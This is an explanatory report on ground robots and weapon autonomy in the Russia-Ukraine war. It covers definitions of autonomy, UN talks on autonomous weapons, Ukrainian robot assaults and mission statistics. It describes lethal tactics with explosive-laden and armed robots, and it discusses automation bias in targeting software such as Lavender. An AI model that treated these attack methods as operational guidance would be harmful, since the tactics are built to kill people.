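# AI and robots in land and amphibious combat: what machines can now do and who decides to kill

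## What it means to hand a combat task to a machine

Military robots are machines that do a job in war with no person on board. Armies have used them for decades to deal with roadside bombs, and both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine now send them into attacks. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, claimed in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without any infantry. Some of these machines rely partly on artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that learns patterns from data and uses them to recognise objects, steer or propose plans. Others use no AI. Soldiers and engineers long thought that no machine could assault a position on land, make a landing on a defended shore, or choose which people to kill.

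Whether soldiers are present and whether a human decides to fire are separate questions, though news of robot attacks tends to confuse them. When a sergeant in a cellar steers an armed robot to an enemy trench by video and fires its gun, his army has no soldier at the trench, but a human makes every decision. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies have used since the 1970s against incoming missiles, finds and fires at targets by itself once the ship's crew has switched it on, with the crew still aboard.

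### Five functions in one attack

An attack can be split into five functions: moving, detecting, identifying, deciding to attack, and firing. An army that wants to clear four enemy soldiers from a trench can send a soldier or a small tracked robot armed with a machine gun. If it sends the robot, it can leave each function to a distant operator or to software.

| Function | Soldier on the spot | Operator by remote control | Software |
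|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Crawls up to the trench | Steers the robot by its video picture | Plans a route and steers round craters using the robot's own sensors |
| Detecting | Sees a helmet move, hears a voice | Watches the video, often with a second view from a drone overhead | Marks warm or moving shapes in the picture |
| Identifying | Recognises a uniform, a rifle, a raised hand | Looks for the same things in a poorer picture | Assigns each shape to a class such as "soldier" or "vehicle" |
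| Deciding to attack | Judges whether this person is a lawful target and worth a shot | Makes the same judgement, perhaps after asking a commander | Applies a rule that someone set earlier, such as "fire at any soldier inside this rectangle" |
| Firing | Aims and pulls the trigger | Aims through the camera and presses a button | Aims the gun and releases the shot |

An army can choose a different level of autonomy for each task in the table. A robot can drive itself to a trench and then wait for a person to take control of its gun. A person can also drive a robot to the edge of a wood and leave it there as a sentry that shoots on its own.

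Firing is probably the least informative row, though it is the one people notice. If an operator marks a man in the video and software then keeps the gun on him and times the shot, the software has fired but a person has chosen who dies. If a program instead picks out the man and draws a box round him, and an operator with two seconds and a blurred picture presses the button, a human has fired, but it is much less clear that a human has decided to kill him.

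Deciding is also spread out over time. A person made the rule about the rectangle, but perhaps an hour earlier, and for a class of people instead of a particular man in view. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), whoever operates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

### Uncrewed, remote-controlled, autonomous

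An uncrewed machine has nobody on board, but a person may still control it. Under remote control, a person steers the machine and fires its weapons over a radio, satellite or cable link. A machine is autonomous in a given function if it performs that function without human input while doing so. The function needs to be specified because a robot that drives autonomously may still need a person for every shot.

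The machines come in three main kinds. A ground robot, or uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), runs on wheels or tracks and carries supplies, wounded soldiers, mines or weapons. A sea drone is an uncrewed surface vessel. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies by video link, usually straight into its target. All three are vulnerable to jamming, which is radio interference that cuts or degrades the signals for control, video or satellite navigation.

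Jamming is one reason armies want software on board. Ukrainian firms sell modules for what the trade calls "last mile" autonomy, a term that covers different kinds of autonomy. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), sorts such weapons into two classes. In one, the weapon makes the final choice of target within limits its operators have set; some anti-ship missiles, for example, can select a particular vessel from a group. In the other, software takes over only if the link to the operator fails. For an FPV drone in its last seconds of flight, the important distinction is whether the software keeps to the tank the pilot picked or looks for one itself. Here, "terminal guidance" means only software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. Automatic target recognition is a separate ability, the detection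 and classification of objects such as tanks or soldiers in sensor data.

Wood and colleagues place full-mission autonomy, in which people give a machine a broad goal and it works out its own plan of attack, at the far end of the scale. Most of their examples are aircraft, generally intended to serve as subordinate "wingmen" to a human pilot.

Software can also shape an attack without controlling a weapon. A decision-support system proposes targets or plans to a person who formally decides. Israel's Lavender, for example, ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, and Israel insists that a human approves every strike. Wood and colleagues think such systems raise a problem that many autonomous weapons don't, because they encourage people to leave a serious judgement to the machine while still appearing to make it themselves. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation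 without adequate checking is called automation bias.

### The human and the loop

Officers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to strike, striking, and checking the result. The "loop" in "human in the loop" is much the same sequence seen as a cycle. It resembles the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the American colonel John Boyd, a standard model of decisions in combat.

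A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can watch the machine and stop it, and out of the loop if they do neither. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) illustrates the two extremes with a pistol, which does nothing until someone pulls the trigger, and a sentry gun, which, once activated, shoots at whatever moves in its sector.

The middle position is hard to define. A commander can switch the sentry gun off, so one could argue that he is on the loop. *Warfare* counts the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself, but treats the difference between the two positions as one of degree. It also puts a self-aiming rifle on the loop, although a person picks every target and the rifle only times the shot, which the definitions above would class as in the loop. In practice, the label probably matters less than how much time a person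 has to intervene. Someone with a stop button and half a second to use it is on the loop in name only. *Warfare* makes this point about Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence, which both allow human control but work too fast for any human to monitor them and react.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the rest of this report, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's policy uses nearly the same words, and so do the Pentagon's critics. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, describes weapons that select and engage targets by sensor processing instead of human input. Neither wording requires AI, so Phalanx qualifies, and some definitions are broad enough to include land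 mines. France has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which would exclude every sentry gun.

No treaty settles what it means to hand a combat task to a machine, but governments are closer to agreement than they were before 2026. A group of government experts spent three years working on a common text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts a dispute over whether to add "identify" to the chair's draft, which covered systems that can "select and engage" a target. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes the verb, so the weapon must be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Because a weapon must be able to do all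 three to be covered, adding "identify" narrows the definition, and a weapon that needs a person to identify the target arguably falls outside it.

Under the same draft, a weapon counts as autonomous even if a human has set the parameters of its targets, so the robot with the rectangle is an autonomous weapon although someone drew the rectangle. On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair distinguished a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. In the trench example, "the four men in that dugout" looks like a human choice of targets, while "soldiers in this wood" seems to leave that choice to the system.

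He also called the paragraph a "working characterization" and stressed that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A capability test makes sense for a treaty, because a ban based on purpose is easy to evade. It is less useful for judging a report from the front, because a drone that can choose its own targets may still have a pilot who chose every one of them. Classifying the drone as an autonomous weapon therefore doesn't establish who chose the target in a particular attack.

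The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the group had adopted the report by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript. Consensus on a description falls short of an agreed legal definition. Türkiye joined on the understanding that the paragraph is descriptive and does not bind anyone's later views. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that the treaty's review conference in November then ended with a pledge to hold further talks within two years and no decision on whether any rules will be binding.

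### Why land looked hardest

Machines first took over whole engagements where the judgments required were simplest. A missile over open sea stands out on radar against an empty background, and its speed and direction are nearly enough to show that it is a threat. Nobody lives in the space around it, and the machine doesn't have to recognize an attempt to surrender.

The first difficulty for a ground robot is movement. It has to get through mud, shell craters, wire and tree stumps. A driver who bogs down can climb out and dig, but a robot with nobody near it stays stuck. Keeping a signal is also harder on the ground. An aircraft at height usually has a clear line to its operator, whereas a vehicle half a metre tall loses its video link behind a bank or a row of houses, even without jamming.

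The enemy also hides. Soldiers dig in, put roofs over their trenches and set out decoys, and long grass may be enough to conceal a man from a camera at a robot's height. Civilians are often still in the area. Some fighters wear no uniform, and a farmer with a spade over his shoulder can look a lot like a man with a rifle.

Surrender and injury are harder still for a machine to recognize. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in the second it takes to raise his hands. A program that labels him "soldier" is right before and after, but the label doesn't establish whether attacking him is lawful. Someone lying still in a ditch may be unconscious or aiming a weapon.

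Easing one of these difficulties can worsen another. Remote control keeps a person's judgement in the attack but depends on a signal that terrain and the enemy both tend to cut. Autonomous software lets the robot work without the signal, but the software must then tell a decoy from a gun and a wounded man from a sniper. If the link fails fifty metres short of a trench, the army must choose between a robot that stops and one that continues without an operator.

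### Teletanks to MULE

Armies tried to remove crews from ground weapons long before any software could do the crew's work. In the 1930s the Soviet Union developed the teletank, a small tank with a machine gun that a crew steered by radio from another tank. The Red Army used teletanks against Finland in the Winter War of 1939–40 and again at the start of the war with Germany in 1941. Britain developed a radio-controlled version of its Matilda tank that same year, partly to draw fire from hidden anti-tank guns, but cancelled an order for 60 because the necessary gearbox change cost too much. From 1942 the German army had the Goliath, a tracked vehicle that carried 60 kg of explosive and was controlled through a cable. It was expensive, slow, poorly protected and dependent on its cable, and few people have judged it a success. All of these machines belong in the remote-control column because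 their crews still made the decisions, only from farther away.

Even driving took decades longer to hand over. Around 1985 the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, drove itself on and off roads at useful speeds. In 2004 DARPA held its Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, but five finished the next year's race. The race tested only driving, one of the five functions, and nobody was shooting at the vehicles.

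Meanwhile, the robots used in war were remote-controlled and mostly handled bombs. American forces had about 150 robots in Iraq in 2004 and 5,000 a year later. The US Army's more ambitious plan was the MULE, a six-wheeled vehicle of 2.5 tons that could climb a one-metre step. In 2002 a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, Boeing's partner on an early prototype, expected an armed vehicle in the field by 2008. Lockheed Martin later developed the MULE in three versions. The army cancelled the transport and mine-clearing versions in December 2009 and the armed one, the last component of the programme, in July 2011. Even the armed version was designed for soldiers to operate its weapons remotely over a network. Armies cancel programmes because of money and changed plans as well as engineering problems, so the cancellation is weak evidence about what a machine could have done.

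### What kinds of evidence there are

Much of what the public knows about robots in the current war comes from videos that armies release. A good video can establish that a machine reached a place and that something exploded there. But armies pick their successes and seldom show the robots that overturned on the way. The videos also usually leave out the operator's screen, which viewers would need to see to learn who chose the target. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a given attack.

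Manufacturers' demonstrations and figures need a different kind of care. The target-recognition software in the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile from the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, learned from more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these frames would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of film, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon. Their comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary more than consecutive frames of film. But the number of frames is uninformative without an error rate on tanks that the software had not seen. They also complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, without scrutiny, and they admit that secrecy forced them to extrapolate in places.

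Interviews provide information that videos and brochures don't. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, comes from Israeli intelligence analysts who talked to reporters, while Israel has played down its targeting software as a glorified Excel sheet. Insiders may know how people use a system, but they may also have grievances or something to sell, and outsiders can rarely check what they say.

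In a laboratory simulation, researchers can run the same scenario a hundred times, change one thing and count the errors, which they cannot do on a battlefield. But the simulation leaves out mud, jamming and an enemy who adapts, and a volunteer at a screen knows nobody will die.

Official texts are reliable evidence of what a government has said it will permit, but poor evidence of what its troops do. Diplomatic texts are also negotiated compromises. After the expert group adopted its report, Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations transcript.

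## Ground assaults by robots in Ukraine

Armed robots supported infantry attacks in this war before anyone claimed that robots had attacked alone. In March 2024, Russian troops used tracked robots with automatic grenade launchers to support an assault near Avdiivka in the Donetsk region, according to Фокус's *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. Since December 2024, Ukrainian units have claimed attacks in which no infantry took part. The best-known claims come from the Khartiia Brigade of the National Guard and the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade of the Third Army Corps.

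### Lyptsi and the surrender near Kharkiv

Khartiia's spokesman, Sergeant Volodymyr Dehtiarov, announced the first such attack on national television on 20 December 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* reported that he spoke of "dozens" of machines near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, including surveillance drones, FPV drones and ground robots with machine guns. He didn't say when the attack took place, who chose the targets or whether anyone occupied the positions afterwards. Pilots presumably steered at least the FPV drones. Dehtiarov remains the only named source for the attack. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American group that tracks the front, commented on the news only to contrast Ukraine's wish to spare its soldiers with Russia's acceptance of heavy losses.

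Much more is known about an attack in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. The 3rd Assault Brigade published a video and a short account, which Hubina (2025), in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, reported on 9 July. The Deccan Herald carried a fuller description the next spring. Together they give this sequence:

1. Several robots that looked like small garden wagons, each with about 30 kg of explosives, drove over open grass towards a Russian trench and dugout. Operators steered them from a distance.
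2. FPV drones struck the fortifications, and an aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear a path.
3. One robot rushed in and exploded. The others held back and watched the position through their cameras.
4. When another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the Russians held up a sheet of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender.
5. Two soldiers climbed out, and drones escorted them to the Ukrainian lines, where they became prisoners.
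6. Ukrainian forces then secured the fortifications and the belt of trees around them.

People made every decision in this attack. Other Ukrainian units had already tried twice to storm the position, so commanders had picked the target long before any robot set off. Operators drove the robots and detonated the explosives, and an operator had to read and interpret the cardboard sign. Mykola Zinkevych, the junior lieutenant who commanded the attack, says in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, that the position fell without a single shot, although the attack used a bomb and a robot full of explosives.

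Zinkevych also called the operation the first in history in which ground robots and drones stormed a position and took prisoners without infantry, but the CNN journalists found this hard to corroborate. The brigade had earlier called it the "first confirmed successful assault" by uncrewed machines alone, seven months after Khartiia announced its own success at Lyptsi. Both claims can be true if the second attack was new because it took prisoners. The brigade had little more than a video to confirm its assault.

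Two infantry assaults failed before the robots succeeded, and Zinkevych says the army lost soldiers in those attempts. The failures are limited evidence that robots were more effective than infantry, because the defenders may have been tired, short of ammunition or few in number by the third attack. The brigade hasn't published how much time passed between the attempts or how many Russians were left.

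In April 2026, Zelenskyy presented the 2025 trench assault as proof that Ukraine could now seize Russian positions with machines alone. The Deccan Herald's report links his claim to that assault, so the April announcement shouldn't count as a second case. He made the claim in the same week that he released a glossy video about Ukrainian weapons, and before a round of meetings with European leaders. He had an obvious interest in the publicity, since he hoped to sell Ukrainian systems abroad or trade them for weapons.

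### Bombs on tracks and guns on turrets

In most of the attacks Ukrainian units have described since then, the robot served as a large, slow bomb. In February 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot company, NC13, released a video of one such attack under the name "Samurai". It shows robots crossing snow, debris and fences towards a Russian ammunition store in an industrial zone while the Russians try for hours to stop them. Ukrainska Pravda's *3rd Assault Brigade releases footage showing its ground robots in action* (2026) counts at least four FPV drones, seven bombs dropped from the air and six artillery strikes in the footage. The brigade says the robots still hit the store. In another NC13 operation, "Alphabet", operators guided a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines more than 20 kilometres and into a Russian shelter, according to UNITED24 Media's description of the corps' video.

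The Khartiia Corps, the brigade's parent formation, made a more elaborate attack in the city of Kupiansk in late February 2026. Russian soldiers had occupied a thick-walled school, stored ammunition there and hung nets over every window to keep out FPV drones. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the attack, described it to journalists, whose report the Deccan Herald carried. The robots set out at night in a snowstorm, which kept most Russian drones away. One fired rockets with thermobaric warheads, which are especially deadly in closed rooms, and drove the defenders back from the windows. Two others then exploded beside or inside the building and set off the ammunition. According to Kopach, the school collapsed on at least nine soldiers.

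The drivers and pilots sat in a city far from the front and worked through relays. One Russian crawled out of the ruins, and the Ukrainians killed him with an FPV drone. A human pilot made that decision, but that alone doesn't settle whether the attack was lawful. Under the law of armed conflict, it also matters whether the man was armed or badly hurt, which Kopach's account leaves out.

Armed robots have appeared more often in defence than in attack. In December 2025, the 5th Separate Assault Brigade released footage of an operator's "Droid" robot firing a heavy machine gun at a Russian armoured carrier at night. Litnarovych (2025) reported the brigade's claim that this stopped the vehicle and broke up an assault.

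The clearest example of ground robots attacking with guns became public in July 2026. Five Russian soldiers had slipped through the Ukrainian lines and hidden in a few small buildings north of Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region. Two ground robots with large-calibre machine guns and three aerial drones, all controlled by operators, killed them (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*). The soldiers were cut off behind enemy lines and apparently unaware that anyone had seen them, so the attack is weaker evidence of how robots would perform against prepared trenches.

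In a smaller attack in May, the 100th Mechanised Brigade used three robots together, according to *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, a report by the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал. One drew the defenders' attention, and another brought 300 kg of explosives to their shelter. The tactic is old and required no new software. Speaking about robot attacks in general in the spring of 2026, Dehtiarov, by then a lieutenant, credited the training of commanders and operators more than any new technology.

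A Kyiv Post reporter visited the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot unit in November 2025 and toured repair shops, training sites and an operations centre. Visits like this show that the brigade has a serious robot force, but the public still depends on the brigade's account of what happened in any particular attack.

### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman in the northern Donetsk region, was the largest operation in which Ukraine says ground robots played an important part. It began in March 2026, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). The Third Army Corps kept silent about it until 15 September, when its commander, Andriy Biletsky, announced the results of the first of four stages.

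The corps claims to have retaken 277 square kilometres, but that total may include land Russia never controlled. Biletsky's first announcement, as reported in h.ua's *Третій армійський корпус офіційно підтвердив операцію «Вівальді» на півночі Донецької області* (2026), distinguished between 75 square kilometres that his troops had cleared and only 10 that they had liberated from occupation. Russia had never controlled the villages in the cleared area, although small groups of its soldiers had slipped into them. By 28 September the corps reported a running total of 176 square kilometres, and the last stage added 101, according to Вільне Радіо's *66 ОМБр, яка брала участь в операції "Вівальді"*. If the running total includes the 75 square kilometres of cleared land, that land makes up more than a quarter of the 277.

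Outside observers agree that the front moved. Clément Molin, a French analyst who works from public images and maps, and the ISW had put the gain at about 200 square kilometres before the corps commented publicly, so Biletsky's first figure was lower than theirs. Радио Свобода's *Украинский Третий армейский корпус сообщил о новых успехах под Лиманом* treated the last hundred or so square kilometres as a claim by the corps. In late November, a spokesman for the 3rd Assault Brigade told ua.news (*Росіяни намагаються повернути втрачені позиції на Лиманському напрямку*) that Russian troops were still trying, without success, to retake the ground.

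It is much harder to tell how much of this the robots achieved. Axe describes aerial drones and ground robots together as the main striking force. Operators used ground robots to clear mines, and they packed old BTR-60 armoured carriers with explosives and drove them by remote control as very large bombs. NC13's robots carried pairs of Bullspike grenade launchers. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), their operators fired these at Russian positions, then drove the robots in and detonated them. The corps also jammed Russian drones during the advance.

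In the most unusual method, heavy bomber drones carried armed ground robots over the contested strip between the armies and set them down close to the Russian positions or behind them. This spared the robots the slow drive through mud and under Russian drones, when they are most likely to get stuck or hit. 24 Канал calls the tactic "Gryphon" and reports that the robots landed more than ten kilometres behind the front and moved "autonomously" to assigned targets. Even by this account, people had already chosen the targets, and "autonomously" may only mean that the robots moved without Ukrainian troops nearby. Defence24 mentions operators in its account of the robots' attacks. The corps is the main source for all of this.

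On 1 September, however, Wilk, Nieczypor and Tarociński (2026), analysts at a Polish research institute, attributed the Russian withdrawal north of Lyman to Ukrainian counterattacks and to supply problems caused by drone strikes, in *Ukraińskie sukcesy na północ od Łymanu*. Russian soldiers who run out of food and ammunition may leave a trench that no robot has attacked. Infantry also took part. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes robots that broke into Russian lines, disrupted the defence and cleared the way for foot soldiers. Vivaldi is therefore good evidence that robots can contribute to a successful offensive, but not that they could take the 277 square kilometres by themselves.

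### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

Two weeks after Biletsky declared Vivaldi finished, Ukraine apparently tried a robot attack on a much larger scale, and it apparently failed. Nearly everything known about it comes from the Russian side. Yuri Podolyaka, a pro-Russian blogger, circulated footage on 1 November 2026, and on 5 November the Russian channel Voyenny Osvedomitel published it with a list of the robots. By this count there were 28:

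| Number | Weapon |
|---|---|
| 18 | Two AT4 grenade launchers each (Swedish, 84 mm, one shot per tube) |
| 2 | A Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher each (American, 40 mm) |
| 8 | Explosives, to detonate together with the robot |

Judging by the weapons, the plan was probably for the two automatic launchers to suppress the defenders from a distance, the AT4s to break open their shelters, and the explosive robots to drive into what was left. According to the Russian channel, reconnaissance spotted the robots on their way, and FPV drones and drones that dropped munitions defeated the attack. Axe notes that the published film is an edited series of drone strikes, and that it isn't clear whether any robot came close enough to attack. It is therefore uncertain whether any of the 28 robots fired and, if any did, who chose the targets. 24 Канал describes them as remotely controlled, like the robots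 in the earlier attacks.

Sources also disagree on other basic facts. One Ukrainian website dates the fight to 28 October, while Axe puts it on or shortly before 30 October. He places it near the village of Druzheliubivka in the Kharkiv region, and 24 Канал places it near the Chornyi Zherebets river. Podolyaka credited Russia's 3rd Motorised Rifle Division with the defence, but 24 Канал names the 144th. Analysts at the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that investigates the war from public sources, linked the film to the Lyman sector mainly because Podolyaka had named the 3rd Division. As of 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, according to Defence24, which also considers the role of infantry unclear. Axe nonetheless calls it the largest "confirmed" robot attack of the war, and 24 Канал's headline calls it the first in history by robots alone, although the robot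 attack at Lyptsi came earlier.

Russian channels benefit from a film of burning Ukrainian robots and might inflate their number. They also had a reason to play up the attack as a threat, and some did. 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026) takes its title, "alarm bell", from a Russian commentator. Ukraine has little reason to confirm a failure. The film probably does show a real attack of unusual size, but the figure of 28 robots comes from the Russian defenders.

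A failure like this hurts the attacker less than a failed infantry assault. Axe puts the price of some models at a few tens of thousands of dollars. At 30,000 dollars each, 28 robots would cost 840,000 dollars, and no Ukrainian soldier would die with them. He argues that Ukraine can accept losing such attacks until one gets through, but that depends on whether a later attack has a better chance than the first. Russian drone pilots also learn from a repelled attack, and their FPV drones are cheaper than the robots they hit.

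### What the mission counts include

Attacks make up a very small part of what ground robots do. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence publishes monthly figures from Delta, the army's battlefield-tracking software. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) gives the figures for late 2025, and *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives those for January to August.

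| Month | Robot missions | Change on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 | – |
| December 2025 | 5,251 | up 79% |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | up 43% |
| February | 7,960 | up 6% |
| March | 9,072 | up 14% |
| April | 11,028 | up 22% |
| May | 14,059 | up 27% |
| June | 16,664 | up 19% |
| July | 19,940 | up 20% |
| August | 25,143 | up 26% |

October brought a record of 31,398, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

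Journalists have disagreed about what the March figure means. The Deccan Herald, citing the ministry, describes more than 9,000 missions by robots "equipped with explosives, machine guns or other weapons". *Number of ground drone missions on battlefield rose to 9,000 in March* (Levytska, 2026) refers to combat and logistical tasks. The ministry's statement at the time, *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), also used the phrase "combat and logistical", but the only tasks it named were delivering ammunition and other supplies and evacuating casualties. In September the ministry gave the total for March again, as 9,072 "logistics and evacuation missions".

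The 9,000 missions in March were therefore overwhelmingly or entirely supply and evacuation, and it is wrong to describe them as armed. The mistake is easy to make because a robot that carries shells to a gun crew under fire is, in one sense, on a combat mission. It is less clear whether the March total also includes a few attacks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also used the logistical label for its half-year total in *Machines instead of people* (2026), and used it again in August in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, had described January's missions as mainly logistics, according to Censor.NET's *Over 7,000 missions with UGVs carried out in January 2026* (2026).

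There is only a rough count of attacks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published in September 2026, reports "dozens" of assault missions so far by robots with remotely operated turrets. Even a hundred would be fewer than one for every thousand supply and evacuation missions in the first eight months of the year. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since "dozens" may leave out robots that operators drove in and detonated.

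The totals for the first quarter of 2026 also differ. Zelenskyy spoke of more than 22,000 missions, Levytska reported about 21,500 and the ministry's April statement gave nearly 24,500. Only the ministry's total fits its own monthly figures, which add up to 24,543. By 1 October the army's reporting module had recorded nearly 168,000 supply missions by ground robots since March, according to ua.news' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). The monthly series can't reach 143,000 by that date, even if September had matched October's record. Either the module's count goes back to March 2025 or it includes reports that the monthly figures leave out.

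None of this casts doubt on the growth, but it has several causes. The number of units reporting robot missions rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, while missions per unit rose only from about 44 to 54. Most of the early growth therefore came from more units starting to use robots, or starting to report their missions. The ministry had also contracted for more than 22,000 robots by August, nearly twice as many as in the whole of 2025.

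### Taking a position and holding it

An assault matters mainly if the attacker can hold the ground it takes. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them with tanks that fight without infantry. But he thinks highly of them for supply, evacuation, mine clearance and, increasingly, fighting.

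The robots' short working life supports him. Most last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy finds and destroys them, according to the Deccan Herald. After robots clear a trench, soldiers must go in to hold it, or at least to change the batteries. Ukrainian soldiers went in to secure the position after the surrender near Kharkiv, and infantry moved into the ruined shelter after Operation Alphabet.

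The strongest evidence that robots can hold ground comes from a single machine. In late 2025 the Third Army Corps said that a ground robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with light maintenance and a recharge every two days. If this is true, the robot did what many people thought only a crewed post could do, and it lasted far longer than most ground robots. The Droid that reportedly stopped an armoured carrier in December 2025 is further evidence. The use of robots to hold and retake positions increased in the six months before September 2026, according to Noone, and Zinkevych hopes to replace a third of the infantry with machines in 2026.

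The 45-day claim comes from the corps itself. The CNN report that repeats it doesn't name the place or describe how often the Russians attacked, and a gun covering a quiet path can stay there for a long time. Recharging every two days means about 22 recharges. Each time, either soldiers came to the robot, through the danger it was supposed to spare them, or it drove away and left the position empty for a while. An operator presumably watched through its camera as well. Even if no soldier was in the position, some had to be near enough to keep the robot running.

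Much of the disagreement about whether robots can hold a position comes from different meanings of "hold". A robot can stop the enemy from crossing a piece of ground for as long as its gun, battery and radio link work, and its fire is as dangerous to a Russian squad in an open field as a soldier's. Occupying the place also requires somebody to search cellars, guard prisoners, repair the shelter and notice a man who crawls in from behind. Vivaldi began with that kind of work. Biletsky's troops had to find Russians who had slipped through in ones and twos and hidden in villages on the Ukrainian side, and a turret covering one road would have missed them.

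Tollast's doubt still looks right for occupying ground. The Ukrainian claims about stopping an advance along a known path are plausible, but they would deserve more weight if someone outside the corps had examined one. A robot that guards a path for a few weeks can free soldiers in an army that is short of them, even if it can never replace the people who took over the trench.

### Successes without a failure rate

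The attack near Kharkiv is enough to show that remotely controlled machines can take a defended trench and bring back prisoners. But the report of one success gives almost no information about how often such attacks work. If a brigade publishes videos of ten successful robot assaults in a year, viewers cannot tell from them whether it tried eleven times or a hundred.

The official statistics don't fill the gap because they count only successful missions. The Kyiv Independent explains that units log each successful robot mission in Delta and earn points, which they can spend on new equipment, including more robots. The ministry says that the results are verified before the system awards the points. This guards against invented deliveries, but a failed mission, such as one where the robot tips into a crater on the way to the front, earns nothing and isn't counted. Robots completed 25,143 missions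 in August 2026, but the statistics don't show whether they set out on 26,000 or 50,000.

Counts of destroyed robots are also a poor guide. Ukrainian officials claimed in November 2026 to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots that year. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports both this claim and a separate tally by the Ukrainian General Staff, which had reached only 3,213 since 2022. One year can't contain more hits than the five calendar years that include it, so the two tallies must use different counting rules. Neither gives the number of Russian robots that got through.

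The attack by the 28 robots is the only publicly known failure among the large cases here, and it became public because the defenders filmed it. Estimating how often robot assaults succeed would require records of attempts that neither army had a reason to publish, such as those in which robots lost their signal or bogged down in a field, or which commanders called off before the enemy noticed.

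## Radio links and driving without an operator

A remote-controlled robot that loses its signal tends to stop where it is. In LB.ua's *Українські військові випробували НРК з автономним керуванням ШІ* (2026), an operator in Ukraine's 429th "Achilles" drone brigade, call sign Veselyi, says that robots halt in dangerous places when the video cuts out and that units lose some of them this way. Software that lets the robot drive itself is one remedy, and a few robots with such software reached the front in 2026.

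Aircraft cope better with a bad radio link than ground robots do. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) explains that a small drone can fly itself to preset points, circle and reconnect after a short interruption, whereas a ground robot needs constant attention. A drone at 100 metres has little to hit, but a ground robot that drives blind for ten seconds may end up in a crater. The ground robot's operator must also stay in touch with the pilots of the drones overhead. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a Ukrainian official calls it a misconception that any drone pilot can sit down and run a ground-robot operation.

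### Four links and how they fail

The simplest link is a direct radio signal between the operator's antenna and the robot's. Jamming, bad weather and terrain can interrupt it, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), and so can vegetation, according to 24 Канал. The frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills block them and wet leaves weaken them.

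Even on a perfectly smooth plain, the curve of the Earth sets a limit. A straight line from an antenna at height h touches the ground at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The lower atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius about a third larger than the real one, roughly 8,500 km. With h in metres, the distance comes to 4.12√h kilometres. For two antennas the distances add up:

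d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) km

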